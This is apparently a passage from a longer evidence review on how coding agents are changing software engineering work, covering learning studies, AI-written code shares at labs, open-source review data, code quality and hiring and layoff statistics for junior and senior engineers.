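Studies of students, some in subjects other than programming, give mixed results. Maier and colleagues found no significant effect on exam scores across ten studies of programming education, but three of those let the AI group use AI in the exam, so their scores did not measure what students had learned. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who had AI while studying a new topic did better on a test, and that the benefit remained a week later. This was partly because they spent less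 time writing and more time looking for information. AI can therefore help people learn if it frees them to do more of the thinking, whereas the developers who handed their Trio tasks to AI did less of it.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that their earlier scores with AI had overstated their ability. A company could likewise overestimate junior engineers if it promoted them for tickets they had completed with an agent. That would affect its supply of future senior engineers, but the developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial spent barely an hour on it, and becoming a senior engineer takes years.

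## Records and interviews from workplaces that use coding agents

Company records, project histories and engineers' own accounts show better than timed tasks how engineers spend their days once agents write most of the code. They cover months or years of real work, but they rarely show what would have happened without AI. Many of the people describing the change also have a stake in it, because AI laboratories sell coding agents and engineers want to still be needed.

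### What the laboratories count

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Both can be true because a person can steer a change without writing its code. For example, an engineer might tell an agent to make a shop's accounts export read from a spare copy of the database, and the agent would write all of the code.

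The 88% is a share of changes, so it does not measure how much work people did. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, and each used to take an engineer an hour. If agents now handle 12 of them alone and the other 88 need ten minutes each, the engineers spend under 15 hours instead of 100. If instead the 12 are five-minute chores, such as updating a version number, and the other 88 are three-hour jobs, the agents working alone have done less than half a percent of the work. A change in which an engineer caught a serious mistake also counts the same as one in which an engineer approved a plan because company rules required it.

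The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates 75% of new code across Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and that developers review this code. But Particle News points out that Google has not explained whether it counts lines, accepted suggestions or merged changes. Such shares can also reflect company policy. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Meta expected 65% of the engineers on some teams to use AI for more than 75% of their committed code in the first half of 2026. An engineer with that target has a reason to use an agent even when typing the change would be quicker.

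Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure is more relevant to engineering judgement than the share of code is, though it depends on what Anthropic counts as leading.

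### Eight times the code

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in its engineers' code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the company's Mythos Preview model quadrupled their output. The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes the real figure is a bit lower.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents have at least doubled researchers' output, even though coding is only part of their job. In the earlier speed-up arithmetic, making execution ten times faster raised output by only 37%, but that arithmetic assumes every part of the work grows together, so the amount of code also rises by only 37%. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code, so either their other work also sped up, or they now use code where they once used something else (such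 as running an experiment instead of debating it), or much of the extra code is worth little.

A standard economic formula allows for that kind of swap:

output = code^s × other work^(1 − s),

where s is the importance of coding. If other work stays the same and s is 0.3, eight times the code multiplies output by 8^0.3, or about 1.9. If s is 0.4, the result is about 2.3. But if the new code is twice as long-winded, so that eight times the lines do only four times as much, the first figure falls to about 1.5. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more code with AI while taking longer to finish.

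Evidence on whether the laboratories' research has sped up is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check these conclusions.

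Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI had automated some components. In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That description is not a measurement, and it may reflect newer models or more enthusiasm. Still, AI writes most of the code at both companies, yet their published assessments of the effect differ greatly, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster a company works.

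### More output than anyone can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company of its own employees, reports that by August 2026 its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The researchers followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. Following the same people is better than comparing enthusiasts with sceptics, who may differ in other ways. But employees may have adopted a tool just as they started a project that suited it, which would make the tool look more useful than it was.

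Agents now produce more than people can check. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing and by monitoring the agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge and implementation. An engineer in Google's Office of the CTO describes a similar shift from writing code to reviewing and integrating it (Boonstra, 2026, *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*).

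Teams have always had to set priorities for review, but those priorities matter much more when they can't review every change. At the shop, an engineer with 40 finished changes and one free afternoon should read the one that caches customers' orders and can probably skip the one that changes a button's colour. To make that choice, the engineer has to know where a mistake would do serious harm.

### Who makes the decisions

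Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This division resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's, in which people decide and agents execute. But "how to do it" can include choosing between designs, so agents may already be making many of the choices that a senior engineer used to make. People may also choose the goals only because the tool waits for instructions, and the records do not show whether Claude would have chosen worse goals.

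Anthropic also found that on coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers. The more someone knew about the subject of the session, the more work Claude did per instruction, so knowing how the accounts department closes its books may help more than knowing how to program. However, Anthropic counted a session as successful if the person got what they wanted, with evidence such as passing tests or committed work, and Opus 5.5's duplicate donation system might well have met that standard. Accountants may also have attempted simpler tasks than engineers did.

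Records from Cursor suggest that software experience helps people use coding agents. Sarkar (2025), in *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*, found that more experienced workers accepted the agent's code more often and were more likely to have it plan before coding. They may give clearer instructions or pick more suitable tasks, but they may also check the code less, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better code. The study also found that companies merged about 39% more pull requests after Cursor made the agent its default.

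Engineers reject a lot of agents' work. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that in SWE-chat, a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real sessions, only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits. Users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back on the agent in 44% of turns. Agents' share of the committed code varied widely, from virtually all of it in 41% of sessions to none in 23%. Some of the discarded code was probably a quick experiment that served its purpose, so the discarded share is not an error rate. But someone had to decide what to keep, and a count of merged lines doesn't measure that work.

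### Two projects that grew twentyfold

Open-source projects have public histories, so researchers can follow them from before coding agents existed. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) analysed all 33,228 pull requests merged up to June 2026 into vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects for running language models. The table compares each project's early months with January 2025 to June 2026. The third row is the first divided by the second.

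| Average | vLLM, early | vLLM, recent | SGLang, early | SGLang, recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per month | 38 | 797 | 42 | 743 |
| Authors per month | 12 | 274 | 14 | 186 |
| Merged pull requests per author | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Comments per pull request | 0.87 | 3.63 | 0.74 | 2.81 |

Merged pull requests rose about 21-fold in vLLM and 18-fold in SGLang, while their typical size hardly changed. Most of this growth came from a roughly matching increase in the number of contributors. Output per contributor fell slightly in vLLM and rose by about a third in SGLang. Li and colleagues suggest that AI may have written a substantial share of the changes, but their argument assumes that the teams did not grow enough to explain the increase.

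They also call the growth "overwhelmingly human-driven", because automated accounts submitted fewer than 0.2% of the merged pull requests. But a change written by Claude Code counts as human if an engineer submits it under their own name, so the data don't measure how much of the code AI wrote.

The data also cannot show what AI caused, because Li and colleagues had no comparison group and did not know when these developers began using AI tools. They divided the history into periods by the tools' release dates instead. Both projects would probably have grown without AI tools, because demand for software that runs language models was rising fast.

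The evidence on review bears most directly on senior engineers. The number of pull requests merged for every 100 opened fell from about 69 to 54 in vLLM and from 70 to 62 in SGLang. In the recent period, the slowest tenth took more than two weeks to merge. Maintainers may have been falling behind or rejecting more poor proposals. In vLLM, total comments rose from about 33 a month to 2,900, and comments per author rose from roughly three to more than ten. These counts include some comments by bots and leave out remarks on specific lines of code, so they only roughly measure how much reviewing people did.

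Li and colleagues describe a "Judgment Gap" between what agents can execute and what leading an engineering team requires, such as knowing when not to build a feature or noticing that a system's architecture is drifting. They conclude that senior engineers with strong architectural judgement have become more valuable. None of their seven metrics measures judgement, architecture or an engineer's value. The conclusion may be correct, but it is their interpretation, and the counts would be the same if agents had made most of the design decisions in those pull requests.

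### Are people still reviewing agents' code?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2025, people merged more than half of agents' accepted pull requests on GitHub without human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. On this measure, developers became more careful as they gained experience with agents. But another study cited in the paper found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

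The answer also depends on what counts as review. In earlier data that Agarwal and colleagues cite, the person who had asked for the change was the only one to examine it in 40.1% of agents' pull requests and 21.5% of human-written ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that person counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they count as the author. For the shop's cache, it seems right to count them as the author, because an engineer who asked for a cache believing the page needed one is likely to check whether it works, but less likely to ask whether the shop should have one.

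Agarwal and colleagues could not explain their findings from these records alone, so they turned to what practitioners had written about code review. The 3,100 "opinions" in their paper's title are blog articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026. The researchers used a language model to extract claims from them, each tied to a verbatim quotation, and used these claims to build a theory with 67 relationships between factors such as reviewers' workload, skill and understanding of the code.

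Their central claim is that review determines whether agents improve or damage software, and that the outcome depends on a team's expertise and how it organises review. This suggests a feedback loop in which a team that approves code it does not understand becomes less able to judge the next change, while careful review preserves that ability. If so, two companies could get opposite results from the same agent, and the one with fewer experienced reviewers would be at greater risk.

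This theory still needs testing. We can't tell from the sources how many engineers hold each view, because people with strong opinions write more posts, vendors write to sell products, and a language model may have written some of the sources. Engineers would also be inclined to publish the idea that expertise matters. Researchers could test the theory by giving randomly chosen teams more time for review and counting the faults that reach customers.

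### Code quality after a team adopts an agent

*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He et al., 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with similar projects that had not. It used a method called difference-in-differences, which treats the change in the similar projects as an estimate of what would have happened to the adopters without Cursor. For example, if warnings from an automated code checker rose from 100 to 150 in the adopters and from 100 to 115 in the similar projects, the estimated effect of adoption would be 150/115, or an increase of about 30%.

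In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain was gone after two months. Warnings rose by about 30% and the code's complexity by about 40%, and both stayed high. Further analysis suggests that the added complexity slowed later work. An agent could therefore make a team look more productive briefly and leave senior engineers with a system that is harder to maintain.

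The method assumes that both groups would have followed similar paths without Cursor. If teams adopted it just as they began a major expansion, some of the extra code and complexity would have come anyway. Code checker warnings also don't always indicate bugs. These projects adopted Cursor before the agents of late 2025 and 2026 existed, so the effect may be a different size with current tools. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 but roughly as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. Because Anthropic sells Claude, repeating He and colleagues' comparison using current agents would provide more convincing evidence than its employees' opinions.

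Faults that reach customers matter more than warnings. In Google's 2025 DORA survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, organisations that used more AI tended to deliver more software but have less stable releases. As Bhati notes, this does not prove that AI caused the instability. Still, even a small decline in reliability leads to more outages when a team also releases more often. If a team goes from 100 releases a year to 130 and the share that cause an outage rises from 10% to 12%, it will have almost 16 outages a year instead of ten, and someone will have to diagnose each of them.

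AI code review can also prevent some outages. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. When the company ran it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had reached customers despite the company's checks at the time, so catching a third of them is valuable. However, the result does not show how many false alarms engineers would have had to investigate.

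### How seniors and juniors divide the work

Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, interviewed ten senior engineers and ten juniors about how they share work with AI. The seniors had at least five years' experience, and the juniors no more than one. The study had three phases:

1. Five seniors described tasks that need knowledge they had never written down, and rated the candidates for a debugging exercise.
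2. The ten juniors attempted the exercise, a fault in a web application, with Cursor's help. They had 30 minutes, and the researchers had hidden the error messages, because such faults can be silent in a live system.
3. Five other seniors reviewed the juniors' code and the instructions they had given the AI, without knowing whose work it was.

Juniors and seniors both gave the AI small, specific tasks when the work was familiar. On unfamiliar work, juniors often relied on the agent too much, or tried to correct its mistakes without a strong sense of what was wrong. Seniors used it more selectively, to generate ideas or handle low-level tasks. Company policy also limited what either group could hand over to the agent. Both groups worried about losing skills and about not understanding their own code.

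This suggests that an agent helps a junior least with the parts of a senior's job where the junior most needs help. At the shop, a junior could safely ask an agent to add a phone number field, but might accept its first explanation of the checkout outage. The evidence is thin, though. The seniors never attempted the debugging exercise, so Feng and colleagues compared what juniors did and said with what seniors said. Engineers may describe their own work as more deliberate than it is, just as METR's developers wrongly thought AI had sped them up. Feng and colleagues also recruited participants through LinkedIn and personal referrals. Newer agents may need less correction.

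### An engineer whose expertise lost its value

Most accounts by senior engineers conclude that experience matters more now. An anonymous engineer with ten years' experience reached a bleaker conclusion in the human in the loop's *LLMs are eroding my software engineering career* (June 2026).

The engineer had specialised in payment systems and joined a finance company to rework one. The job included writing design documents that weighed options, such as ways to avoid charging customers twice. A manager said these documents were taking too long and recommended using more AI. The engineer expected this to fail, but found that the models, with some steering, could work out how to structure such systems. The engineer had taken years to learn how to do this and had considered it the hardest part of the work.

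The engineer saw a similar change in debugging. The engineer estimates that Claude 4.5 solved about 60% of bugs when given some context and a record of where the program had failed, but it sometimes gave a plausible but completely wrong answer. With the models available by June, agents solved about 90% at the first attempt, including bugs across several systems that would once have taken two days or that the engineer could not have solved.

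These are one person's estimates, and they are much higher than agents' scores on most diagnosis benchmarks. The bugs were probably easier on average than those in the benchmarks, since the recorded point of failure is often close to the cause. An experienced engineer also knows what context to supply and is more likely to notice a wrong answer, so a junior engineer might not get the same results. But the account deserves some weight because the author gains nothing from saying that a decade of specialised knowledge is now "promptable".

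The engineer does not expect juniors to take over, because someone still has to review the code and steer the agent. In the post, the engineer argues that a senior generalist with an agent can now match what a payments specialist used to offer, which makes the specialist "just another off-the-shelf engineer". Companies might then need just as many senior engineers but have less reason to pay extra for any particular one.

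The engineer believes that agents are still bad at architecture and at keeping code organised. Left alone, they duplicate code and tangle the parts of a program together. Li and colleagues expect judgement about such things to become more valuable, but the engineer says "nobody cares anymore". If many employers don't care, being better than AI at architecture will do little for a senior engineer's pay, at least until the tangled code costs those employers enough for them to notice.

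## Hiring, layoffs and the demand for senior engineers

If agents were replacing senior engineers, employers would probably hire fewer of them or pay them less. Jobs data can show whether that is happening, but not whether AI is the cause, because other influences on hiring changed at about the same time. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and higher rates make it more expensive for companies to expand. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and some then cut back. A 2022 tax change stopped US companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. Investors also pressed some companies to cut costs.

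AI could also save labour without reducing employment if cheaper software raises demand enough. TPRI (2026), a Boston University research group, says demand rose that much after earlier productivity gains.

### Software jobs in 2026

The number of software jobs in the US is still growing, but more slowly than before. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve economists, uses a monthly household survey to track people in occupations that rely heavily on programming. It calculates how fast coder employment would have grown if coders' share of jobs within each industry had stayed the same. For example, if half of all coders work in an industry that grows by 4% a year and the other half in one that grows by 2%, coder employment should grow by 3%. If it doesn't grow at all, something specific to coders accounts for the missing three percentage points.

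After this adjustment, coder employment was growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. AI may be the cause, but the method assumes that a slump shrinks every occupation in an industry equally, whereas companies short of money may postpone new software before they cut anything else. The estimate also compares the years before and after November 2022, but coding agents only arrived in 2025.

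More recent figures suggest that demand has stalled. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) found that the number of open engineering roles at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% in the past year. There were fewer open roles in November than in March. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000.

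Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen 44% while hires have fallen 17%. Rachitsky takes this to mean that great engineers are getting harder to hire. But the figure for openings is global, while the one for hires covers only the United States, and companies sometimes advertise jobs they are in no hurry to fill. Hires also fall when fewer people change jobs, even if the number of engineers stays the same.

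These totals combine senior and junior engineers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software listings rose by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among young developers fell by 20%. Listings are weak evidence of how many senior engineers companies employ, but companies replacing them would have little reason to advertise for more.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

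The most detailed evidence on age comes from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, which had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. That left it 19% lower in the exposed jobs than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10% over the same period.

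Employment trends also differed with how people used AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the model does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude mostly did the task. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where Claude more often helped. This pattern is consistent with AI substituting for beginners and complementing experienced people.

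Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap other than AI, and they do not claim that AI caused it. The table gives employment growth in the most exposed group minus growth in the least exposed group, in percentage points, for firms with records going back to 2018.

| After allowing for | Aged 22–25 | Aged 35–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | +0.1 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −1.1 |
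| Remote work | −15.2 | +1.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | +1.4 |

Adjusting for education changes the gap the most. Jobs exposed to AI employ more graduates, so the gap may partly reflect something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But language models are also good at textbook knowledge, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the margin of error for young workers is about 11 points, so the true gap could be zero.

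Interest rates are harder to rule out than the table suggests, because the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly in industries that make goods. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised rates but before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that interest rates affect employment overall but are not a good explanation for why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Their later data support this argument, since the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and then fallen.

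Some of the decline reversed a pandemic boom. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, which leaves them 17 points below where they started.

The ADP firms may also not be typical of employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13.2 points at these firms but only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The gaps were much closer in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 points at the ADP firms and 21.3 in the survey. Many software engineers work in those industries, so the discrepancy matters less for them than for the economy as a whole.

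The near-zero figures in the right-hand column are the most relevant to senior engineers. Whatever reduced young people's employment had no comparable effect on experienced workers. However, the column covers everyone aged 35 to 40 in these occupations, including bookkeepers and receptionists, and a 38-year-old developer is not necessarily a senior engineer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got nearly the same result for young workers after leaving out computer occupations. This counts against the theory that over-hiring by technology companies explains the gap, but also shows that the finding is not mainly about engineers.

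Pay moved much less than employment. Software developers were a partial exception, because the pay of 22- to 25-year-olds grew somewhat faster than that of older developers for a while after ChatGPT's release. Pay would change this way if juniors with AI were doing work that used to need experience. But average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a company has five juniors on $80,000 and five on $120,000, for an average of $100,000. If three of the lower-paid juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $109,000. The data also leave out bonuses and company shares, which are a large part of many senior engineers' pay.

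### Junior hiring at companies that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares companies rather than occupations, using LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has ever advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They accounted for 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of the jobs.

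Junior employment at AI adopters and other firms followed parallel paths until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters by about 9% relative to the other firms within six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and that trend did not visibly change after 2022. So there is no sign that these firms began replacing senior workers, and little sign that AI made them want more.

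Slower hiring again explains most of the decline. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors a quarter relative to other firms, which Hosseini and Lichtinger describe as a fall of about 80% from the earlier average of 5.06. That percentage is misleading if the average covers every firm in the study, because adopters employ over four times as many people as the average firm. If their junior hiring was also four times the average, the fall was closer to 20%.

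A company in trouble might stop hiring and advertise for AI specialists at the same time. To account for this, Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes any shock that affects both equally. The drop was still about 9%. They also found that adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to unexpected interest-rate changes between 2015 and 2021. This check is useful but not conclusive, because the rate increases of 2022 and 2023 were unusually steep.

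Junior employment at firms that adopted AI began to fall in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. This is surprisingly early, because AI could then do little of a junior's job unaided. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected AI to take over entry-level work and cut hiring in advance. If the firms expected too much, the decline may be temporary. The data end in March 2025, so they contain almost nothing about coding agents.

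The study also offers a rare test of whether AI lets less experienced people do senior work. If it did, tasks once found mainly in advertisements for senior jobs should have started to appear in those for junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no such shift at companies that had adopted AI, and tasks that AI can do became less common in their advertisements for junior jobs. The advertisements cover many occupations and end in April 2025, and employers may be slow to rewrite them. Still, they show no sign that companies were giving senior work to juniors with chatbots.

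### Layoffs blamed on AI

Some companies have said that AI let them cut staff. Narayanan and Kapoor examine three such announcements from 2026 and conclude that all three are "AI washing", which means blaming AI for cuts that have other causes.

In February, Block, the company behind Cash App, announced that it was laying off 4,000 people. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI was "enabling a new way of working" with smaller and flatter teams, and pointed to how much models had improved in late 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing Bloomberg and the Guardian, reply that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under severe financial pressure. They also quote a Cash App data scientist who saw "very limited gains in productivity" from AI and declined an offer of a 75% raise to stay.

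Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said that it wrote 65% of the company's new code. But an activist investor, Irenic, had published a letter on 31 March pressing Snap to make changes, and the company has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 150 of the cuts were in the augmented reality division and covered many kinds of role, whereas they would expect AI to affect programmers across the company. This is good evidence about those 150 jobs, but weak evidence about the other 850.

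Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May, alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Reporters attributed the cuts to AI, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many management layers.

These cases show that the announcements are poor evidence of what AI can do, though AI may still have played a part at Block or Snap. A company that has hired too many people may be able to cut more deeply if it also has useful agents. The best check would be whether Block's remaining engineers deliver as much over the next year or two as the larger staff did. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how many of those laid off were senior engineers, and any who managed others may have been laid off for the reason Intuit gave.

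In New York, what companies tell investors about layoffs can be compared with what they tell the government. Since March 2025, companies reporting a mass layoff to the state have had to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to it, and then name the technology. According to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026), more than 160 companies, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. The state's labour department told Narayanan and Kapoor that one company, Nespresso, had ticked it by late May. Its notice covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 people laid off, or 0.2%.

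As the National Law Review observes, either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or companies were not reporting it. Companies have some reason not to report it, since ticking a box on a government form brings no benefit and may attract attention, whereas telling investors about AI can make a layoff sound like progress. The form also misses companies that shrink by hiring fewer people, and both seniority studies found that firms had adjusted this way.

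### Cutting jobs before AI can do them

Many executives say they have cut staff because of what they expect AI to do. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the gap as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. Many may, but it can also make sense to cut hiring before there is proof that agents can do the work. Suppose 10% of a company's engineers leave each year, and it expects to need about a fifth fewer in two years because of agents. If it stops replacing leavers today, it will have 81% of its current engineers by then and will not need layoffs. If it waits for proof, it may have to lay off people it has just trained. But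 if the agents fall short, the remaining engineers will have to cover the missing work.

Executives have so far overestimated how often AI would reduce headcount. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% of respondents in 2026 reported that it had. Still, 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a survey in which 44% of finance chiefs planned some AI-related job cuts. The researchers calculated that these cuts would total about 502,000 jobs across the US economy in 2026, or 0.4% of all jobs.

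The companies' case is stronger in technology than elsewhere. In an October 2025 Goldman Sachs survey, the bank's own bankers said that 11% of their client companies were cutting jobs because of AI, compared with 31% in technology, media and communications (Fortune, 2025). Technology companies have used coding agents longest and can see internal records that outsiders cannot, so they could be the first to learn that they need fewer people. But the bankers rely mostly on what their clients tell them. A Gartner study that Fortune (2026) covered in May also gives reason for doubt, because 80% of the companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology reported workforce reductions, whether or not the technology was producing a return.

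### Where the next senior engineers come from

Almost every senior engineer was once a junior. If companies hire fewer juniors, fewer people will get the years of practice that senior work requires, and companies could end up short of seniors even if agents never replace any.

Suppose an industry hires 100 juniors a year, 60 of them become seniors after eight years, and each works as a senior for 30 years. The industry has 1,800 seniors at any time. If junior hiring falls by a fifth, the number of seniors stays the same for eight years. After that, the industry gains 48 new seniors a year instead of 60, and ten years later it has 120 fewer than before, or about 7%. The shortage would therefore take 18 years to reach even 7%, and by then coding agents may be very different.

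Even a company that expects this has little reason to prevent it on its own. It would pay for a junior's training, and the junior could then take a senior job elsewhere. Each company may therefore prefer to let others do the training, and all of them would later compete for the same few seniors.

So far, researchers have measured only slower hiring of young and junior workers, and how much AI has contributed is uncertain. The shortage of senior engineers is a forecast, which assumes that hiring stays low, that companies will still need as many seniors, and that young engineers won't get their experience elsewhere, such as at start-ups or by working for themselves. The juniors who do get hired might learn faster with AI or, as Shen and Tamkin's trial of programmers learning Trio suggests, learn less. If seniors do become scarce, their pay will rise, and people could easily mistake the increase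 for evidence that AI has made seniors more productive.

### What the jobs data can test

Jobs data are most useful for testing whether companies employ fewer senior engineers because of AI. So far they show no fall in employment among experienced workers, either in occupations exposed to AI or at firms that adopted it early. But they don't measure how much work each person does. If a company uses the labour that agents save to build more software, employment stays flat and the saving doesn't appear in the data. To measure the saving, researchers would need to track each company's output as well as its staff.

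If juniors with AI were taking over senior work, companies would want more juniors and fewer seniors, and the pay gap between them would narrow. Hiring has moved in the opposite direction, which is fairly strong evidence that this was not happening on a large scale. That could have changed since agents improved, and only better data on pay at each level, including bonuses and shares, could show whether experience is losing its value.

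Jobs data are least useful for judging whether an agent can do every part of a senior engineer's job. An agent could have that ability for a year or more before companies trusted it enough to change whom they employ, and even then a law could require them to keep a person in charge. A company could also dismiss its senior engineers because of a forecast and find out later that the agent couldn't do their work.
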